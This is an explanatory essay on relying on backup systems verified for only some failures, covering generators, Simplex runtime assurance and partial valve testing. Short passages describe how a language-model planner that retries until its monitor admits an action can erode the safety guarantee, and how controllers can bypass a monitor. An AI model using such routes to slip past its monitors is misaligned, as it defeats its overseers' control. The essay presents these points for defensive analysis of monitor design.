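# Relying on backup systems that are verified for only some failures

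## What it means to rely on a partly verified backup

In safety engineering, a backup is a function that takes over, stops a process or limits the harm when the main system fails. Hospitals keep diesel generators for power cuts, chemical plants have emergency shutdown valves, and some fighter aircraft carry software that pulls the aircraft out of a dive when the pilot cannot. Engineers have often shown that such a backup works for certain failures under certain conditions, but not whether it works in other cases. They and their regulators then have to decide whether this evidence is enough to run the plant or fly the aircraft. Developers of AI systems face a similar decision, because they rely on monitoring and shutdown mechanisms that nobody can fully verify.

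### The parts of a backup

In a hospital with a standby diesel generator, the public grid is the *primary system*, the one that normally does the work and whose failure the backup is there to handle. The generator is the *backup*, or fallback. A *monitor* detects the failure and triggers the backup; here it is a circuit that measures the voltage on the incoming line and sends the generator a start signal. Once the generator is up to speed, an automatic transfer switch disconnects the hospital's essential circuits from the grid and connects them to the generator. All of these parts have to work, and so do more mundane ones such as the starter battery. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Five reasons emergency generators fail when you need them*, a trade-press article, warns that the failure of any one part can compromise the whole supply. A companion piece, *Five more reasons generators fail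 when you need them the most*, lists dead starter batteries as a leading cause of failure.

Each power cut is a *demand*, an occasion when the backup has to work, and the chance that it fails to do so is its *probability of failure on demand*. *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems* (Marqusee and Stringer, 2023), a report for the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), recommends assuming that a well-maintained diesel generator is in working order 99.5% of the time, fails to start on 0.94% of attempts, and runs for an average of about 1,100 hours before breaking down. If the breakdown rate is constant, the chance of running for t hours without a breakdown is e^(−t/1,100). The chance that the generator powers the hospital throughout a two-week cut (336 hours) is therefore 0.995 × 0.9906 × e^(−336/1,100), or about 73%. For a one-hour cut it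 is about 98.5%. So the probability of failure on demand is roughly 1.5% for a one-hour cut and 27% for a two-week cut, and a single figure means little unless it comes with a duration.

These figures are also for well-maintained generators with unlimited fuel. A group of poorly maintained generators in Hong Kong, which Marqusee and Stringer use for comparison, ran for an average of only 61 hours before failing. The estimates have also changed. Three years earlier, *Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability and Installation Energy Security* (Marqusee, Ericson and Jenket, 2020) put the two-week figure for a well-maintained generator at 80%.

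The *verified set* is the set of failures and operating conditions for which someone has shown that the backup works. For the hospital, it might be power cuts of up to a day, with a full tank, a dry basement and ordinary winter temperatures. *Coverage* is the share of demands that fall inside the verified set. The trade-press articles mention two conditions outside it whose effects a monthly test run on a mild, dry day would not reveal. A flood can reach fuel tanks and pumps in the basement even when the generator is above ground, and extreme cold can make diesel form wax crystals that clog the filter.

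Some engineering papers use "coverage" more narrowly. *Formal Analysis of SEU Mitigation for Early Dependability and Performability Analysis* (2017), a study of programmable chips for spacecraft, defines it as the probability that a system detects a fault, given that the fault exists. This describes only the monitor, which could detect every fault even if engineers had verified the backup for only half of them.

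The grid and the generator can also fail together, for example if one flood reaches both the local substation and the hospital basement. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables both the primary system and its backup, or several backups at once. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after they have counted every safeguard. If a safeguard is incomplete or degraded, the operator may adopt a *compensating measure*, which is a restriction or an extra precaution. For example, a hospital whose generator is out for repair might hire a mobile one and postpone elective surgery. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

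### Stopping and carrying on

A *safe state* is a condition that an operator can put a system into, and that it can stay in, without serious harm. A lift or a production line is usually in a safe state when it is stopped. At the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, either of two protection systems can shut down ("trip") the reactor. Littlewood and Rushby count the tripped reactor as being in a safe state in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012), although its fuel still gives off heat and needs cooling.

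*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on automatic safety backups for control systems, compares what different vehicles can fall back on. Ground vehicles and aircraft that take off vertically can stop somewhere safe. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so the best it can do is fly a safe holding circle. A spacecraft can settle into a safe orbit.

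The tutorial opens with a case from May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, the F-16's automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The primary system was the pilot, and the backup had to fly the aircraft because switching something off would not have helped.

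Stopping is generally easier than carrying on. *A model of actors and grey failures* (2022), a theoretical paper on fault tolerance in software, uses an older distinction between safety (the system never reaches a bad state, though it may halt) and liveness (the system eventually reaches a good state). According to the paper, a design that only guarantees the halt is simpler to achieve but often isn't what users want. Engineers also have to verify that a backup that carries on will work for as long as the emergency lasts, whereas an emergency stop only has to work once. This is why the generator's chance of failure is so much higher over two weeks than over an hour.

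### Three ways to be left unprotected

A hospital with a working generator can still lose power if the failure is outside the verified set, such as a flooded basement or a power cut that outlasts the fuel. Better maintenance would not help in these cases, but the hospital could extend the verified set by moving the tank, arranging fuel deliveries, and then testing the new arrangement.

It can also lose power because the backup fails in an outage it was verified to handle. For example, the engine may not start even though the outage is short, the weather is mild, and the tank is full. In this case maintenance does help, and a second generator might too.

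Detection can also come too late. *Time to harm* is the time between the start of a failure and the point when nobody can prevent the harm any longer, which can come well before the harm itself. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, but no brakes can stop it in time. A car at distance d from the wall that can brake with deceleration a can stop in time only if its speed v satisfies v² ≤ 2ad.

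Suppose the car is 1,000 feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour (about 147 feet per second) when its primary controller fails, and the emergency brakes can slow it at one g. It needs about 334 feet to stop. Without braking, it will hit the wall after 6.8 seconds, but the brakes must start within 4.5 seconds to prevent a collision. If a monitor triggers them at five seconds, the car will hit the wall even though the monitor detected the failure correctly and the brakes may work exactly as they did on the test track.

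### The residual failure rate

A simple formula puts these pieces together. Let f be the average number of demands per year and c the coverage. Let p be the backup's probability of failure on demand inside the verified set, and q the same probability outside it. In an average year f × c demands fall inside the verified set, and the backup fails on a fraction p of them. The other f × (1 − c) demands fall outside, and the backup fails on a fraction q of those. Adding the two gives the rate of failures that nothing catches:

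residual failure rate = f × [c × p + (1 − c) × q]

Suppose the primary system fails once in ten years (f = 0.1 a year), and the backup fails on one demand in a thousand inside the verified set (p = 0.001) and, pessimistically, on every demand outside it (q = 1). If coverage is 90%, the rate at which both fail is 0.1 × (0.0009 + 0.1), or about 0.0101 a year. Without a backup, the failure rate would be 0.1 a year, so the backup cuts it about tenfold, although its test record alone would suggest a thousandfold reduction.

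| Coverage c | Failures a year inside the verified set | Failures a year outside it | Total a year | Reduction against no backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00009 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | about 10 times |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0011 | about 90 times |
| 0.999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | about 500 times |

At 90% coverage, demands outside the verified set account for 99% of the total rate. Making the backup flawless inside the verified set (p = 0) would lower the rate from 0.0101 to 0.0100, a change too small to notice. Raising coverage to 99% would lower it to about 0.0011. Demands inside and outside the verified set contribute equally at about 99.9% coverage, and above that level most of the remaining risk comes from demands inside the set, where the backup's reliability has been measured.

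Late detection is easy to overlook because it has no term of its own in the formula. Both p and q include it only if they are measured from the moment the primary system fails. Measuring from when a technician presses the start button leaves out the monitor. If the backup fails on one demand in a thousand when triggered in time, and the monitor is too late on one in a hundred, the true p is about 0.011. At 99% coverage, the residual rate is then 0.0021 a year, nearly double the figure in the table. Common causes also belong in p and q, since both are the chance that the backup fails given that the primary system has just failed.

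Setting q = 1 is deliberately harsh, since a generator that nobody has tested in severe cold may still run in it. With q = 0.5 and 90% coverage, the rate halves to about 0.005 a year. But a lower q needs a justification, and by definition no one has shown that the backup works in the untested conditions. Reducing f lowers the whole rate, so a more reliable primary system helps even against demands that no one foresaw. Hobbs and colleagues similarly see automatic safety backups as an addition to some confidence in the primary controller, not a substitute for it.

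The formula counts failures but not how much harm they do. An NREL comparison of diesel and gas generators reports that most power cuts are short, and that fuel problems are most likely in long, widespread ones. A hospital that has verified that its generator can run for a day might therefore have high coverage, while the few demands outside the verified set are regional disasters, when it has the most patients and the least outside help. Converting the residual failure rate into residual risk requires weighting each failure by its harm.

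### Why coverage is the weak number

Engineers can estimate p, at least roughly, by starting the generator many times and recording how often it fails. Coverage is harder to estimate because it is a share of all the demands that will occur, and the usual method starts from a list of the demands that someone has thought of.

Suppose a team lists 50 equally frequent failures, shows that the backup handles 49 of them, and reports 98% coverage. If one in ten real demands comes from a failure not on the list, true coverage is 0.98 × 0.9, or about 88%. With the other numbers as before, the team expects 0.0021 unprotected failures a year but gets 0.0119, between five and six times as many, even though every test it ran was sound.

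Standard practice depends on the list in the same way. *Functional safety* (2016), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for protective systems in process plants, sets numerical targets for the average probability of failure on demand. It derives the requirements for the protective system from a hazard and risk assessment, and describes such systems as addressing "any residual identified risk", so the requirements may not cover a risk that the assessment missed. The spacecraft-chip study suggests validating its detection coverage by deliberately injecting faults, which is a good method, but in a typical campaign somebody has to choose the faults or the model that generates them. Littlewood and Rushby raise a deeper version of the problem, which is that the safety properties engineers write down may themselves be wrong, so that an event everyone afterwards recognises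 as a failure violates none of them.

Operators can correct the list only slowly from experience, because with one demand per decade, a single plant's history is hardly enough to distinguish 90% coverage from 99%. Coverage can also fall without any change to the backup. Marqusee and Stringer report that long power cuts are becoming more frequent, so a generator verified only for short ones covers a shrinking share of its demands.

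### Evidence for each number

The most direct evidence for p is repeated testing under realistic demands, together with service records that count both attempts and failures. Littlewood and Rushby add that if a backup is simple enough, a formal specification and a proof that the software meets it can support the stronger claim that the backup has no critical design faults. But a failure probability from testing holds only for the mix of demands in the tests, and a proof about a physical system holds only for a mathematical model of it. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, guarantees derived from a model no longer hold when the real system departs from it significantly.

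Those assumptions help determine where the verified set ends, so proofs and tests also matter for c. Estimating c also requires knowing which demands arise and how often. Hazard analyses list the expected demands, service records show the common ones, and engineers often first learn of demands nobody had anticipated from accident reports. Evidence about q is the scarcest. It comes from tests that deliberately go beyond the stated conditions, from design margins, and from the occasional emergency in which a backup handled a demand that no one had verified it for. If none of this evidence is available, the cautious value for q is 1.

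## What mathematical proof can show about a backup

A test shows that a backup worked in the cases tried, while a proof can cover infinitely many cases, such as every combination of speed and distance at which a car's emergency brakes might have to take over. Proof is therefore potentially the strongest evidence for a very small p, the backup's probability of failure on demand inside the verified set. But the proof applies only to a mathematical model, so engineers still need other evidence about the real car.

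### The Simplex architecture

Much of the work on proofs about backups builds on a design called the Simplex architecture, which control engineers introduced in the 1990s so that they could safely upgrade a control system while it was running. The primary controller performs well, but nobody has verified it, and today it may be a neural network. The backup controller is simpler and more cautious, and engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe from a known set of starting states. A monitor decides which of the two is in command. (The literature calls these parts the advanced controller, the baseline controller and the decision module.)

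In each control cycle, which may last a fraction of a second, the following happens:

1. The monitor reads the current state of the system, such as its position and speed.
2. The primary controller outputs a command, and the monitor uses a model to predict every state the system could reach by the end of the cycle if it carried out that command.
3. If the backup could recover from all of those states, the command goes through.
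4. If there is even one state from which the backup might not recover, the backup takes over.

The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the backup can recover. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) defines it by two conditions. The region contains no state that violates the safety requirement, and a system that starts inside it never leaves it while the backup is in control.

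The recoverable region is usually smaller than the set of states that the safety rules allow. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which is still in an allowed state but can't stop in time. The monitor therefore has to act at the edge of the recoverable region, because waiting until the edge of the allowed states would be too late. The recoverable region also depends on the backup, so a car with better brakes has a larger one.

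### A braking example

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v, and its emergency brake takes t seconds to engage. The earlier stopping condition must then include the distance vt that the car travels during the delay, so the car is in the recoverable region if the obstacle is at least vt + v²/(2a) away, where a is the deceleration.

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the car travels 10 metres before the brakes engage and 25 metres afterwards, so it needs 35 metres to stop. On a slippery road where the brakes manage only 4 m/s², it needs 10 + 50 = 60 metres. A proof that assumes braking at 8 m/s² doesn't apply to the slippery road. If the monitor switches to the backup there when the obstacle is 35 metres away, as designed, the car will still be moving at about 14 m/s when it hits.

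Engineers could instead prove that the backup works for any braking rate between 4 and 8 m/s². The monitor would then have to switch at 60 metres on every road, which is 25 metres earlier than necessary on a dry one. Wider assumptions generally make the backup take over more often when nothing would have gone wrong. They also still exclude some conditions, such as ice that allows only 1 m/s², where the car needs 210 metres to stop.

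If one demand in fifty happens on a road more slippery than the proof assumes, coverage is at most 98%. With the earlier figures of one demand per decade and q = 1, the car then has at least 0.002 unprotected failures a year, even if the proof is flawless and p is zero.

### What engineers have to prove

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) sets out what must be proved for this kind of design. SOTER is a programming framework for robots. The programmer defines a safe set, which the system must never leave, and a smaller set inside it where the monitor may hand control back to the primary controller. The monitor runs once every Δ.

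| Part | What engineers have to establish |
|---|---|
| Backup controller, safety | From any state in the safe set, the system stays in the safe set for as long as the backup is in control |
| Backup controller, recovery | After a finite time, the backup brings the system into the inner set and keeps it there for at least Δ |
| Return of control | From any state in the inner set, no commands at all could take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ |
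| Timing | Both controllers run at least once in every period Δ |
| Primary controller | Nothing about its quality, only which commands it can output |

The backup has to keep the system inside the safe set from any point in it, so a moving vehicle's safe set must account for speed, as the recoverable region does. Without the recovery condition, the drone would still be safe, but it might stay under the backup's control forever and never finish its job.

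The monitor switches to the backup if any possible commands could take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ. It has to look two periods ahead because it will not check again for one period, and the backup may need up to another period to act. Suppose the monitor in the braking example runs ten times a second and the car cannot exceed 20 m/s. The car can cover 4 metres in two periods, so the monitor has to switch at 39 metres or less. If it checks at 39.5 metres, the primary controller stays in control. By the next check, the car could be 37.5 metres away. The monitor then switches, and the backup still has a tenth of a second to act before the distance falls below 35 metres.

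The proof does not depend on how the primary controller chooses its commands, so engineers can retrain or replace the controller without redoing the proof. This is a large part of the design's appeal for machine learning, where developers change the software often and can rarely verify it.

Desai and colleagues built three such modules for a surveillance drone, covering its route planner, its flight controls and its battery. These rules are conservative. The battery module, for example, lands the drone once the remaining charge, minus the most that any commands could use in two periods, is less than the charge needed to land from the drone's maximum height. In a test of the flight controls, the drone flew a short course in 10 seconds with the unverified controller alone, but it sometimes collided. It took 24 seconds with the backup alone and 14 with the two combined.

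Even a complete proof covers only the requirement that someone wrote down. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested a Simplex monitor that checks for collisions and other driving hazards. In their simulations, the car received faulty mission commands to skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or take routes it didn't have the fuel for. The monitor detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car completed its mission 44% of the time, the same as with no monitor. The monitor's definition of safety did not mention checkpoints, so this is hardly a defect in Simplex, but such limits are easy to forget when someone describes a system as provably safe.

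### Checking the backup's plan at runtime

The first row of the table is often the hardest to establish. If the equations of motion and the safety limits are linear, engineers can compute a verified backup and a switching rule with standard optimisation methods. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) write in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that there is no direct method for nonlinear systems. They instead leave the backup controller unverified and check each plan it produces.

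In each cycle, the primary controller outputs one command. The backup controller then produces a plan, a sequence of commands that starts with the primary controller's command and is meant to end somewhere safe, such as at the side of the road. The monitor simulates the plan and accepts it only if the system would stay within its limits for the whole sequence and while repeating the last command forever afterward. If the monitor accepts the plan, it stores the plan, and the system carries out the first command. If the monitor rejects the plan or runs out of time, the system carries out the next command from the last accepted plan.

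The safety proof is a short induction. The system starts with a safe plan stored. In each cycle, the monitor either replaces that plan with another safe one or continues with it, and the remainder of a safe plan is still safe. So the system always has a safe plan stored, whatever the two controllers output.

Safety alone is easy to guarantee, since a monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy the theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second result about when the primary controller keeps control throughout. Its commands must always leave some way to safety, the backup must find a safe plan whenever there is one, and the monitor must accept every safe plan.

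Researchers tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The backup used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft designed with two aircraft in mind. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. Under Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex can also interfere less. In a four-aircraft case that both systems handled safely, the networks kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart and Black-Box Simplex kept them 1,600 feet apart, which allowed them to fly much closer to their intended routes.

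A margin of half a foot is less alarming than it sounds, because the monitor is meant to let the primary controller operate freely until it reaches the limit. But the monitor predicted the aircraft's motion with the same kind of model that simulated it, so real aircraft would need extra separation to allow for errors in the model. Mehmood and colleagues show how to do this in a simpler simulation with seven robots. Their monitor allows for bounded errors in position and speed, or bounded disturbances, by computing everywhere the robots might end up. The calculation took about two milliseconds on a laptop.

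### Leaving the verified set with a way back

Engineers may have verified a backup for a set of states that is too small to be useful. *Online reachability* lets the system leave that set, but only while the monitor can show that the backup would bring it back safely. "Reachability" here means calculating every state that the system could get to from its current state.

*Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022) applies this to a spacecraft that must keep pointing within a certain angle of a target direction. Before passing on a command, the monitor calculates every state the spacecraft could reach under the primary controller over a short time, and every state it could then reach under the backup. The monitor passes on the command if all of these states are within the pointing limit and the spacecraft is certain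 to be back in the verified set by a deadline.

Calculating the reachable states exactly would take too long, so the monitor encloses them in boxes that are somewhat too large. If every state in a box is safe, the real spacecraft is safe too. If part of a box crosses the limit, the monitor switches to the backup, perhaps unnecessarily. On a test platform at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a person used a joystick to give potentially unsafe commands, and the monitor overrode them when necessary. Each check took about a millisecond, and the controller updated about ten times a second.

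In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan used a similar method for two small drones flying in a vertical plane. Their monitor changes the primary controller's command only as much as needed to keep a safe return possible. Calculating the reachable states took less than five milliseconds and choosing the new command took less than one, which allowed 100 updates a second. In a flight experiment, an unsafe controller sent both drones to the same point and the monitor kept them apart. The backup may never run in this design, since the proof only requires it to be available. This is good for performance, but ordinary flights therefore provide little evidence about whether the physical backup works.

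Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge the recoverable region during operation. When a command would take the system outside the region, their software tries to prove that the backup could recover from the new states. If the proof succeeds, the software permanently adds those states to the region. If it fails, the software searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region, and adds any patch it finds to the backup. If it finds no patch, the backup takes over.

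In their example, a number x must stay between −3 and 8. The initial proof covers only values from −1 to 2, but the primary controller pushes x as high as it can. When x is about to reach 4, a new proof succeeds and the proven region grows to include 4. At 6, the original backup would let x rise past 8, so no proof is possible. The repair routine finds that two "down" commands bring x back to 4, and extends the region to 6. A second repair extends it to 8, the safety limit.

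The larger case study simulates a racing car on the Spielberg and Silverstone Formula One tracks. The software needed many new proofs on the first lap and about 40 a lap later on. Computing the initial region took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, each new proof took less than a second, and a check without a new proof took about 10 milliseconds. If a proof takes too long to run live, the backup can take over while the software finishes the proof for next time. Repair is much slower. Simulating ten laps took 4 hours for Spielberg and 18 for Silverstone when the software had to construct most of the backup, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing this before deployment.

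The software can also try to verify a larger area around each new state. In one comparison over 15,000 control cycles, quadrupling the size of these areas cut successful extensions from 2,945 to 803, because each one covered more. But more attempts failed, and the backup had to step in 268 times instead of 123.

The car's backup steers to the middle of the track and stops. However, the model lets the car change speed instantly, so its stopping distance is zero. For a real car, the recoverable region would be too large, for the same reason as on the slippery road. The study is good evidence that software can extend a recoverable region automatically, but not that the extended region would be safe for a physical car. All of these methods enlarge the set of states that a proof covers without changing its assumptions about the machine and its environment. If the assumed braking rate is too high,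 the software will keep adding states from which the real car cannot recover.

### Trying again until a command passes

Classic Simplex checks one command per cycle with a deterministic rule. In some newer systems, the primary controller, such as a language model used as a planner, generates many candidate actions, and a monitor applies a statistical test to each. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this affects the safety guarantee. The preprint is marked as a draft (version 0.5) and contains theorems but no experiments.

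Suppose the test wrongly admits an unsafe action 5% of the time, and the primary controller keeps submitting new actions until one passes. If all of the actions are unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes in k tries is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40% for 10 tries and 92% for 50. The primary controller doesn't have to be malicious, since retrying after a rejection is a normal way to use such systems.

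The exact numbers depend on the independence assumption. If the test makes the same error on every action, the chance of accepting an unsafe action stays at 5%, and if its errors never coincide, the chance reaches 50% after 10 tries. The chance would also be lower if some of the candidates were safe, because one of those might pass first. But in general, a 5% error rate per proposal doesn't mean the system has a 5% error rate.

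Wan and colleagues solve this by checking the whole admissible set. The monitor calculates which actions it will allow, and the 5% limit applies to the chance that any of them is unsafe. The primary controller can then submit as many actions as it likes, or pick the worst one in the set, and the chance of carrying out an unsafe action in that step is still at most 5%. Wan and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a limit that holds for every possible primary controller. An action is unsafe here if it has no certified way back. Such an action may turn out to be harmless, so the condition is sufficient for preventing accidents (given a certified backup) but not necessary.

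The risk also accumulates over time, so a 0.01% chance per step allows a total risk of up to 10% over 1,000 steps. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend using statistics only to estimate the system's state. The monitor keeps a range of possible states that has a high probability of containing the true one throughout the operation, and a deterministic calculation allows only actions that are safe for every state in the range. The total risk is then at most the chance that the range misses the true state, plus the residual risk in the certificate for the backup. The range has to contain every true value at once, and thirteen independent 95% intervals do this only about 51% of the time.

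This doesn't help if the sensors can't distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one. Suppose the car from the braking example is travelling at 20 m/s and is 45 metres from the obstacle. Carrying on for another moment is safe if the road is dry and unsafe if it is slippery. Let α be the chance that the monitor allows an unsafe action when the road is slippery, and β the chance that it refuses to let the car carry on when the road is dry. Let δ measure how well the sensor data distinguish the two roads, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Wan and colleagues prove that

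α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the data are identical for both roads (δ = 0), a monitor that lets the car continue 95% of the time on a dry road must also let it continue at least 95% of the time on a slippery one. With δ = 0.5, the figure is still at least 45%. A better algorithm cannot lower these minimums. The operator can install a better sensor, keep the car off roads that might be slippery, or treat every road as slippery and brake at 60 metres.

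### What every such proof assumes

The model has to be accurate, or wrong only within stated bounds. Abate and colleagues allow for unexpected forces on the spacecraft only up to a fixed size, and the guarantee no longer holds if a larger one occurs. Desai and colleagues assumed that all obstacles were stationary and known in advance, and that there was no wind. Engineers can widen such bounds, but the backup will then take over more often. Somebody still has to measure the real disturbances to find out whether the bounds are wide enough.

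The monitor also needs accurate information about the current state. Desai and colleagues assume that the software estimating the drone's position and speed is trustworthy and accurate within known bounds. The monitor can easily allow for a known error. If the distance reading in the braking example could be 3 metres too long, the monitor can add 3 metres to its switching distance. But if a sensor gives a plausible reading that is wildly wrong, the monitor may not switch when it should.

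Timing assumptions can fail even when the switching logic is right. Desai and colleagues ran their drone software in simulation for 104 hours and about 1,500 kilometres of flight. They report 109 takeovers in which a backup avoided a potential failure, and 34 crashes. In every crash, the monitor had switched correctly but the computer had not run the backup controller in time. If the crashes are separate from the 109 successful takeovers, the backup failed on 34 of the 143 occasions it was needed, or about 24%, although the system's proof allowed no failures. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent these crashes, but they left that to future work. Black-Box Simplex is less exposed to slow checks because the system can fall back on its stored plan, but the computer still has to send the stored commands on time.

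Finally, the primary controller must have no way around the monitor. If it can sometimes send commands directly to the motors, the proof does not limit those commands. A policy can also create a bypass. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rule that skips the check whenever the primary controller reports high confidence. If the controllers and the monitor share hardware, a faulty controller could also crash the operating system that the monitor runs on, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest putting the unverified controllers on separate hardware. Wan and colleagues' guarantee covers a single gate through which every command must pass. For a system with several gates on separate channels, they say that part of the analysis would have to be redone.

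## What tests can show when the full emergency cannot be staged

Engineers can check many of the assumptions behind a proof by testing the real machine. They can test a car's emergency brakes by braking hard on a wet road and measuring the stopping distance. For other backups, a realistic test is too dangerous or too expensive. Nobody will start a blowout in a working oil well to see whether the blowout preventer seals it, or break the main coolant pipe of a power reactor. Engineers instead test part of the backup, run the backup on simulated demands, or test a smaller version. They then have to work out how much they can learn from the result about the real emergency.

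### Moving a shutdown valve part of the way

An emergency shutdown valve in a chemical plant may stay open for years and then have to close within seconds. Typically, compressed air holds it open against a spring. In an emergency, a small electrically operated valve, called a solenoid valve, releases the air, and the spring closes the main valve. A full test stops the flow and usually the plant, so some operators run one only every few years. Shutting down and restarting a plant also carries risks.

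In a *partial stroke test*, the operator moves the valve a short way and back while the plant keeps running. *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes* (Kriescher, 2025), a doctoral thesis on these valves, gives the usual distance as 5% to 20% of full travel. The test shows that the solenoid valve releases the air and that the main valve is not stuck. It can't show that the valve would close completely or seal once closed.

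*Imperfect Proof-Testing*, a set of university lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, gives an example of how to estimate what the test misses. The shares in its table come partly from a database of equipment failures and partly from expert judgement.

| Dangerous failure | Share of all dangerous failures | Fraction that a partial test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Does not start to move | 32% | 100% |
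| Starts to move but does not close fully | 8% | 0% |
| Starts to move too late | 16% | 100% |
| Takes too long to close | 24% | 70% |
| Leaks when closed | 20% | 0% |

Multiplying each share by its fraction and adding the results gives 65%. Rausand and Lundteigen then multiply by 0.89 because the test itself can go wrong, for example if a faulty sensor misreports the valve's position, which leaves about 58%. Engineers call this figure, the share of hidden dangerous failures that a test reveals, the *proof-test coverage*, C. It differs from the coverage c used so far, which is a share of demands.

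C also depends on what counts as a failure. Kriescher notes that reducing the flow is typically enough to prevent the accident, although company standards often require a tight seal. If leaks don't count as failures, the last row of the table is excluded, and the same test on the same valve has a C of about 72%.

### What more frequent testing can achieve

A hidden failure can happen at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. If such failures occur at a rate λ and the interval is T, the chance that the valve is out of order at a random moment is therefore about λT/2. With two kinds of test, the average probability of failure on demand is

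PFDavg ≈ C·λ·T1/2 + (1 − C)·λ·T2/2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until a test or a demand reveals them, C is the proof-test coverage of the partial test, T1 is the time between partial tests, and T2 is the time between full tests. The formula omits repair time and assumes that a full test finds every remaining failure.

Suppose λ is one failure per million hours and the operator does a full test every five years (43,800 hours). Without partial tests, the average probability of failure on demand is 10⁻⁶ × 43,800/2, or about 0.022. The operator then adds monthly partial tests (every 730 hours) with C = 0.7. The failures these tests can reveal contribute 0.7 × 10⁻⁶ × 365, or about 0.0003, and the others contribute 0.3 × 0.0219, or about 0.0066. The total is about 0.0068, less than a third of the original figure.

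More frequent partial tests would barely help. Even if the operator moved the valve every minute, the average would stay above 0.0066, because failures that only a full test can find contribute that much. In *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the British safety regulator HSE, the numbers are different, but partial tests have a similar limit. Testing every three months reduces the average from 0.032 to 0.015, and testing hourly would reduce it only to 0.014.

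The difference matters for compliance. IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, and its parent standard IEC 61508 divide safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). For functions that rarely have to act, SIL 1 requires an average probability of failure on demand below 0.1, SIL 2 below 0.01, SIL 3 below 0.001, and SIL 4 below 0.0001. The monthly partial tests would therefore move the valve from the SIL 1 range to the SIL 2 range. The level of the whole shutdown function also depends on possible failures in the sensors and control logic and on the standards' other requirements.

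The chance of an undetected failure also rises between full tests. Just before a full test, the chance that the valve has one of the failures that partial tests miss is about 0.013, twice the average for those failures. HSE therefore advises that the demand rate multiplied by the interval between full tests should be much less than 1. Otherwise, a real emergency might well be the first to reveal the failure. With one demand per decade and a full test every five years, the product is 0.5, which is too high to count as much less than 1.

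### How well anyone knows C

With the other numbers in the example unchanged, C has to be at least about 55% for the valve to reach the SIL 2 range. Rausand and Lundteigen's 58% would be just enough, giving an average of 0.0095, while 50% would give 0.011.

Published estimates vary too much to settle what share of failures these tests find. For full-stroke tests in which the valve closes completely but nobody checks the seal, the estimates Kriescher collected ranged from 35% to 90%. Estimates for partial tests also varied widely. When he compared two methods himself, their results for partial tests differed by up to 22%. According to Process Industry Informer's *Partial Stroke Tests*, proof tests typically find 40% to 90% of the failures that a device's own diagnostics miss, but tests that reach 90% are difficult to carry out.

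Some of the variation reflects real differences between tests. A working group described in Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, distinguishes four levels of partial test, and the simplest uses no instruments. An operator who only sees the valve move knows it was not stuck today. To predict whether it will move next time, the operator also needs to know how much spare force the actuator (the part that drives the valve) still has, which shrinks with age.

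Even a full-stroke test misses some failures. Valve Magazine's *Are your safety instrumented systems proof tests effective* puts the test's typical coverage at about 70%, and *Why does my proof test coverage change with partial stroke testing*, a blog post by the certification company exida, uses 60% in its example. Failures that neither partial-stroke nor full-stroke tests find can remain until someone overhauls or replaces the valve.

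Suppose the partial test finds 70% of failures, the full-stroke test finds another 20%, and the last 10% go undetected until an overhaul after 20 years. That last 10% alone contributes 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 87,600, or about 0.0088, and the total rises from 0.0068 to 0.0134. So even with a full-stroke test at the top of the published range, the valve is back in SIL 1.

The failure rate is even less certain. Kriescher compared four databases and found dangerous failure rates for these valves from about 200 to 2,500 per billion hours. The example assumed 1,000, but across that range its original result of 0.0068 could be anything from 0.0014 to 0.017.

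These uncertainties matter most when operators use partial tests to save money, doing full tests less often while keeping the calculated average the same, rather than to make the valve more reliable. In the example, the formula would let them wait more than 16 years between full tests and still get 0.022. But if C is really 0.5, the average would be about 0.036. Partial tests also cause some wear, and Kriescher warns that some devices for limiting the valve's movement leave it unable to shut down the process during the test. Partial tests are still well worth doing in many plants, but it seems unwise to use an uncertain C to justify a much longer wait for the full test.

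### Counting failure-free demands

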